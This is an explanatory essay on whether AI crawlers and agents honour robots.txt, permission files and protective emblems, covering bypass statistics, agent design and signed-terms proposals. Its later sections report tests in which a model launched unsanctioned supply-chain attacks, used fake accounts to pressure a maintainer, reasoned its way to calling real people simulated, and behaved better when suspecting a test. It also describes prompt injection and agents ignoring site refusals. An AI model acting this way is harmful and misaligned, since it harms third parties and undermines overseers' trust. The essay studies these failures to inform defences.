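Academic tests cover a few websites for a few weeks. TollBit and Cloudflare see traffic to far more sites, all year round, but both sell publishers ways to control or charge AI companies, so they gain customers when robots.txt looks ineffective. Their figures may still be right, but outsiders can't check the underlying logs as they can check data that researchers release.

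According to PPC Land, TollBit counts every request for a refused page as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. This is a fair measure of how often bots go against publishers' wishes, but not of how often operators break their promises, because it includes fetchers whose operators openly claim an exemption.

| Period | TollBit's finding | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Over 26 million bypasses | Pages fetched, with no total for comparison |
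| April–June 2025 | 13.26%, up from about 3.3% | Share of all AI bots' requests |
| October–December 2025 | 30% | Share of all AI bots' scrapes |
| October–December 2025 | 42% | Share of ChatGPT-User's scrapes |
| January–June 2026 | About 15% | Share of identified page fetchers, on European sites |

The March figure comes from TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), and the next figure comes from its *State of the AI Bots* (2025). The trade publication Digiday reported the two figures for late 2025, and PPC Land reported the figure for 2026.

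The bypass figures of 30% for late 2025 and 15% for early 2026 aren't comparable, so they don't show that bypassing halved. The later figure covers only Europe and only fetchers that open pages for users, and it seems to count fetchers instead of requests. The rise during 2025 is easier to interpret, but some of it may have happened because publishers put more articles off limits in robots.txt. If a fetcher ignores robots.txt and picks articles at random, its bypass rate equals the share of articles that are off limits to it, so doubling that share doubles the rate.

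A new fetcher may have a low bypass count only because few site owners know about it and have written a rule against it. In early 2026, only 9% of the European sites in TollBit's data refused Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. TollBit avoids this problem when it looks only at the sites that refuse a particular bot. On that measure, ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that refused them by name. But a single forbidden request is enough for a site to be counted, so bots that make more requests will tend to look worse.

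Digiday also reports that bots ignored refusals at the median European site nearly three times as often as at North American sites. Olivia Joslin, a co-founder of TollBit, speculated that AI companies want text in Europe's many languages. That might explain why bots visit European sites more, but it doesn't explain the lower compliance.

Measured compliance also depends on the mix of bots. Fortune (2026) cites a HUMAN Security report in which training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. On TollBit's network, however, bots that fetch pages for answers had overtaken training crawlers by early 2025. If training crawlers obey more often than these bots, HUMAN Security would find a higher overall compliance rate than TollBit, even if each bot behaved identically on both networks.

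#### Cloudflare's view of the traffic

Cloudflare handles requests before they reach its customers' servers, so it can see visitors that a customer's own log leaves out. If Cloudflare blocks a crawler, someone reading the site's log may conclude that the crawler obeyed robots.txt when it was actually kept from reaching the site.

In Cloudflare's August 2025 dispute with Perplexity, undeclared requests made up 11% to 23% of the daily traffic that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity (3 million of 28 million requests at the low end, and 6 million of 26 million at the high end). This share doesn't measure how often Perplexity disobeyed sites, because the undeclared requests may have included pages that sites allowed, and the declared crawler may have fetched some pages that sites disallowed.

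Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* calls the company's enforcement "far more effective than voluntary standards like robots.txt". Its effectiveness depends on how many crawlers Cloudflare recognises. Liu and colleagues tested an early version of Cloudflare's AI-blocking feature by sending requests to their own site under more than 600 bot names. The feature blocked 17 AI bots but let through some others, including Applebot and OpenAI's search crawler. Cloudflare did not tell customers which names were on its list.

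### What a server's log cannot show

A server log can show that a crawler fetched a page, but not what the crawler's operator did with the page. Even an assistant that fetches a page to answer a question might not use it. After Chen and colleagues changed a page, OpenAI's service fetched the new version but still answered from the old one in about 60% of follow-up questions. In other cases, it answered from a saved copy without sending the site a request.

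Training is even harder to observe, because it happens on the developer's own computers, often months after the crawl. Cui and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by giving several models sentences from websites that barred AI crawlers and asking for the sentence that followed each one. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro came very close to the original in 112 of 1,796 cases (6.2%), more than any other model they tested.

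This is weaker evidence of disobedience than it looks. The prompts for the commercial models listed words from the real sentence that the answer had to contain, and a model may sometimes rebuild a sentence from such a list without having seen it before. The sentences also dated from before 10 May 2023, three months before OpenAI documented GPTBot, so developers may have copied them before the sites refused crawlers. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the developers may instead have got the text from a licensed source or a data broker.

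When a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can search it. Cui and colleagues found that FineWeb, an open dataset built from Common Crawl's copies, contained 197,151 pages from 75 websites whose terms prohibit AI training. But some of the sites whose terms they examined had not put that prohibition in robots.txt. The design magazine *Dwell*, for instance, allowed every crawler to fetch everything. Common Crawl's software could have obeyed such a file and still collected pages whose owner did not want them used for training.

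Most large developers do not publish their training data, so a publisher would have to test the model itself. The *Gazette* could put a unique, meaningless sentence on a refused page and ask future models to complete it. If a model did so correctly, that would be good evidence that the sentence had reached the training data, though not that the developer's own crawler had collected it. Failure would prove very little, because models do not memorise everything they train on. To find out whether a developer had kept a refused page out of training, an investigator would need the developer's records of what it collected, when, and which rules applied at the time.

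## Making an AI agent honour a signal

Anthropic's fetcher reads robots.txt before it opens a page for a user and OpenAI's does not, but this is weak evidence about the two companies' AI models. A fetcher is ordinary software that downloads a page and passes the text to the model, which may receive no information about the site's robots.txt file. Chen and colleagues found similar differences in how fetchers respond to server problems. A server can send a *Retry-After* header to request that clients wait before trying again, but none of the services waited as requested. After a server error, Anthropic's fetcher gave up, OpenAI's tried again and xAI's sent several requests at once.

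An agent may click buttons, submit forms and run commands as well as fetch pages, so its developer has to decide where to put each rule.

### Where a rule can take effect

Suppose a reader asks an agent to collect everything the *Harbour Gazette* has published about a flood, and the newspaper's robots.txt file closes its archive to automated clients. The developer could make the agent comply at any of four points:

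- *The tool.* The program that fetches pages checks robots.txt first. If the file refuses access, the program gives the model a notice of refusal instead of the article.
- *The instructions.* The text that the developer gives the model before each task tells it to follow robots.txt.
- *Training.* The developer trains the model to respect refusals even when nobody has mentioned them.
- *A human decision.* The agent stops and asks the reader what to do.

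A check in the tool is the most dependable of these for a rule with a clear answer, because no argument from the user, the model or a web page can change the result. But it covers only connections made through that tool. If the agent can also run commands on a computer, the developer needs to put the check at a point that all the agent's connections must pass through, such as a network gateway.

A refusal notice also has to be clear, because a model that receives only an error code may treat it as a technical fault and try another way to get access. The automated visitors that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent to merchants' websites followed a stricter policy of recording every barrier as a finding and never bypassing it.

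The study also allowed for an AI assistant in a person's own browser. The person had to approve the specific merchant and each step, and the assistant could not log in, fill a cart or pay. This much supervision is practical for a small study, but a shopper who had to approve every step would save little effort by using the assistant.

### Rules in code and rules in words

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file, *agent-permissions.json*, that combines rules for the tool with rules for the model. It covers what an agent may do on a page, whereas robots.txt covers which pages a program may fetch.

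Its *resource rules* apply to particular buttons, links and forms. A site could forbid agents from clicking certain elements, let them click "Post" at most 10 times an hour, or require them to get a person's confirmation before following a link. The software that operates the browser checks these rules just before each action, so a forbidden click never reaches the page.

Its *action guidelines* are sentences for the model to read. One example forbids agents from sending direct messages to users but lets them write to the site's administrators. A language model can understand a rule such as "do not impersonate an administrator", which a programmer could not easily reduce to a list of forbidden buttons. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that putting such a sentence in the model's prompt does not guarantee compliance.

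Judgement also helps when a clear rule gives a bad result, such as when a strict robots.txt check stops an agent from reading an article aloud to a blind subscriber. Code can check a digital emblem's signature, but it takes judgement to decide whether suspicious traffic means someone is misusing the marked server.

The safest way to combine the two is to let the model be stricter than the code but never more lenient. If the code allows a page but the model detects a refusal in the text, the agent can still hold back. If the code blocks the page, the agent can only refer the decision to a person, who may make an exception. Having to wait for approval would be a real drawback for the blind subscriber, but the model could not approve its own exceptions.

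Marro and colleagues have written a Python library that applies the resource rules. They hope the makers of popular agent software will turn such checks on by default, so that anyone who wanted to ignore a site's rules would have to switch the checks off.

### How models treat third parties

Recent tests suggest that developers should not rely on a model's judgement alone. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

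During the attack, the model described its targets as simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model would have stopped if it had known they were real. The researchers replayed the task in a simulation with no internet access. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

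The evidence did not lower the attack rate. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section with an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The explicit prohibition therefore had a large effect, but the facts alone had none. That is mildly encouraging for signals that ask for restraint, such as robots.txt, and discouraging for signals that only state a fact, such as a hospital's coordinates. But a 12% failure rate is far too high when the signal is meant to protect a hospital, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition was also in the agent's own summary, which an agent has more reason to trust than a notice on a stranger's website.

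Mythos 5 attacked even though it was able to recognise the harm. With about four edits, it told the researchers more often than not, when they asked it separately, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they gave such answers. The exception, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the likely explanation is "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found was for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. When Anthropic investigated related incidents, it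 found similarly biased reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) notes that two earlier OpenAI models took such actions less often.

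Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never attacked, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, which may be why they behaved better. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and the results may not apply outside cybersecurity tasks.

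When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not harm to outsiders. A check in code is a practical obstacle that works regardless of how the model assesses the target.

#### Tests with actual signals

*ScrapeBench* (2026) tests agents with websites' real refusals. It covers the robots.txt files and terms of service of 1,895 of the most visited websites, of which 1,626 prohibit scraping. Given neutral prompts, the agents complied with the refusals less than 5% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show whether they read a refusal and carried on or never looked for one, but a check in the fetching tool would help in both cases.

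Nobody seems to have published a similar test with a digital emblem or a humanitarian notification. A good test would give an agent the same task three times, once with a genuine emblem on the target, once with a false one and once with none. An agent that stopped for both the genuine and the false emblem would protect hospitals but would be easy to fool.

### Signals and prompt injection

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file in the hope that an agent will obey them. Developers therefore try to make agents treat the text they find as information, not commands. A protection signal is also text from a stranger, meant to influence what the agent does. An agent that ignores all such text, so that attackers can't take control of it, will also ignore a hospital's emblem.

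Marro and colleagues recognise that a malicious site could put a prompt injection in the action guidelines. They advise developers to treat the file as untrusted, keep its rules separate from the user's task and limit which parts of the file can affect critical actions.

#### Restraint and action

The content of the request also matters. An agent that wrongly obeys a notice to send the user's files to an unknown address lets a stranger use its powers, while one that wrongly obeys a notice to stay out of an archive causes the user to miss some articles. An agent can therefore follow many requests for restraint without trusting the people who wrote them.

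A permission file can both restrict what an AI agent does and direct it somewhere new. In the examples from Marro and colleagues, a file may ban the agent from clicking a button and also give the address of a programming interface to use instead. Developers could apply the bans automatically and treat the address with the same suspicion as any other link. This would be more trusting than treating the whole file as untrusted, but an attacker would gain little from it.

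#### False requests for restraint

Obeying a signal can also cause harm. If an agent is checking whether two medicines are safe to take together and obeys a refusal on the page that warns against combining them, its user may miss the warning and come to harm, even if the refusal is genuine. A false refusal would have the same effect, and a false emblem on a military server could stop an agent from carrying out a lawful operation.

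Developers can limit the damage by giving each signal no more authority than its author has. Anyone may be able to post a comment under an article, but only someone who controls the server can change its robots.txt file, so an agent should give very little weight to an instruction to leave that appears in a comment. The *Gazette* can use its robots.txt file to close its own archive, but that should not stop the agent from reading about the flood in another newspaper.

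The agent should also tell its user what it left out and why. The user could then look at the page themselves or question a suspicious refusal. If the agent silently skipped the page, the user might wrongly conclude that the *Gazette* had published nothing.

### How sure an agent has to be

An agent often cannot be certain that a mark is genuine. One simple rule is to hold back when

p × H > C

where *p* is the chance that the mark is genuine, *H* is the harm from ignoring a genuine mark, and *C* is the cost of holding back. The agent should therefore hold back whenever *p* is greater than C/H.

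Suppose a military agent finds an emblem on a server it is about to disable. In invented units, disabling a hospital's server would do 1,000 units of harm, and leaving the server alone would do the army 20 units of harm. The agent should therefore leave the server alone if the chance that the emblem is genuine is above 20/1,000, or 2%, even if the emblem is probably false. The stakes are much lower for a page in the *Gazette*'s archive. If ignoring a genuine refusal does 2 units of harm and skipping the page does 1, the threshold is 50%.

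#### Why a low threshold rewards false claims

The 2% threshold protects hospitals well, but an enemy could exploit it. Suppose 90 hospital servers display genuine emblems and the army cannot tell these from false ones. Under the rule, the army will spare every marked server as long as more than 2% of the emblems are genuine, which allows almost 4,500 marked servers in total. The enemy could therefore protect about 4,400 military servers with false emblems. If it added many more, the army would ignore every emblem, including those on the hospital servers.

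Raising the threshold to 50% would allow fewer than 90 false emblems. But the army would then ignore an emblem with a 40% chance of being genuine, accepting 400 units of expected harm to save 20.

Checking signatures eases this dilemma by making false emblems harder to pass off as genuine. Human review can help with the emblems that remain doubtful. Suppose a specialist can always find out whether an emblem is genuine, at a cost of 3 units, and the army then spares the server only if the emblem is genuine. The expected costs are as follows.

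| Chance that the emblem is genuine | Disable the server | Hold back | Ask the specialist | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 3.02 | Disable |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 3.2 | Ask |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 5 | Ask |
| 90% | 900 | 20 | 21 | Hold back |

With these numbers, asking has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance is between about 0.3% and 85%. A false emblem in that range would gain the enemy only a delay. In practice, specialists make mistakes and have limited time, so the range would be narrower, but it would probably still include most doubtful cases.

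#### What the rule leaves out

The rule deals only with doubt about the mark. If the loss from holding back were 2,000 units, the formula would favour disabling even a server that certainly belonged to a hospital, which the law of war forbids unless the hospital has lost its protection. A low *p* isn't permission to attack, because the army still has to verify that the server is a military objective.

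The results for Mythos 5 suggest that the model carrying out the operation should not estimate *p*, because Mythos 5's errors about who was real all favoured going ahead. A separate program could check the signature and estimate *p*, and a person could set *H* and *C* in advance. An army might still set *H* too low, but investigators could find out what value it had used.

### Agents in cyber operations

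The example may soon be realistic. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working paper for states, notes that some AI tools can now perform complex tasks at every stage of a cyber operation, from scouting a network to causing the final effect. State operators and civilian hackers are adding AI to their operations.

The ICRC is concerned that AI could make these operations faster, larger and more autonomous, and so raise the risk of indiscriminate attacks, damage to critical civilian infrastructure and uncontrolled escalation. It is also concerned that some widely available tools have inadequate guardrails, which could give these abilities to people who don't know the law of war or don't care about it. It asks states to consider whether existing law gives enough protection against increasingly autonomous cyber tools or whether those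 tools need additional limits.

In its answers on military AI, the ICRC also says that AI should support human decisions rather than replace them. This is difficult at the speed of a cyber operation. If an agent probed 1,000 servers in an hour and a person spent one minute on each, the review would take almost 17 hours. The agent's software could instead check every server for an emblem, block any action against the marked ones and send only those cases to a person.

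Checking for an emblem would not protect a hospital that doesn't have one. An older approach, restricting a program to specified targets, also covers unmarked hospitals. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2009, spread to many computers but activated only where it found a particular kind of industrial control software. An army could require both checks, so that an agent acts only against targets a commander has approved and stops if one of them turns out to have an emblem.

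Criminals and careless hackers can remove either check from software they control. The only remaining safeguards may then be the model's training and any filters its provider applies.

### Permission files and signed terms

A server can refuse to deliver a page, so websites don't have to rely entirely on agents to comply. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file called *agents.txt* that sets different rules for personal agents, subscribers' agents, training crawlers and malicious bots. In its example, a personal agent may read up to 100,000 tokens (small chunks of text) a day, and a training crawler needs a licence. The server would automatically choose which rules to apply based on how each client describes itself and its purpose.

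According to the proposal, agents.txt is therefore "not an honor system". That seems too optimistic, because the server still depends on bots to describe themselves honestly, and a malicious bot has no reason to request the rules that would exclude it.

Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, is clearer about the limits of such a system. His file sets terms for each part of a site and each purpose. The *Gazette* could open its articles to search engines, charge AI developers $0.002 for each article they use for training, and refuse training on its subscribers' pages. A request would then work like this:

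1. The agent signs its request, including a statement of its purpose.
2. If it is acting for a subscriber, it adds a token that proves the subscription without revealing the person's name.
3. The server checks the signature, the token, the purpose and any payment against its terms.
4. It either sends the page with a signed receipt or explains why it has refused.

Chowdhury distinguishes what a site can enforce, what it can audit and what it has to leave to a contract. Before delivering a page, the site's server can enforce an identity check, a price and a ban on using the page for certain purposes. Afterwards, the site can audit the agent by comparing its stated purpose with its visible behaviour. If a company said it would only quote an article but reproduced all of it, the site could withdraw the company's access. The site has to rely on a contract to govern what the company does privately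 with the text, including training a model on it.

The signature proves who stated the purpose but doesn't prove that the statement was true. The system cannot force a scraper to sign, but it gives honest agents a reason to by reserving paid pages and subscriber access for those that do. The checks are fast, adding between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to each request in Chowdhury's tests. Adoption is likely to be harder, since agents gain little from signing until many sites offer something in return.

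The receipts could also add to the evidence from a unique sentence planted on a page. If a company requested an article only for search but its model completed the sentence planted there, the receipt would show what the company had promised the *Gazette*.
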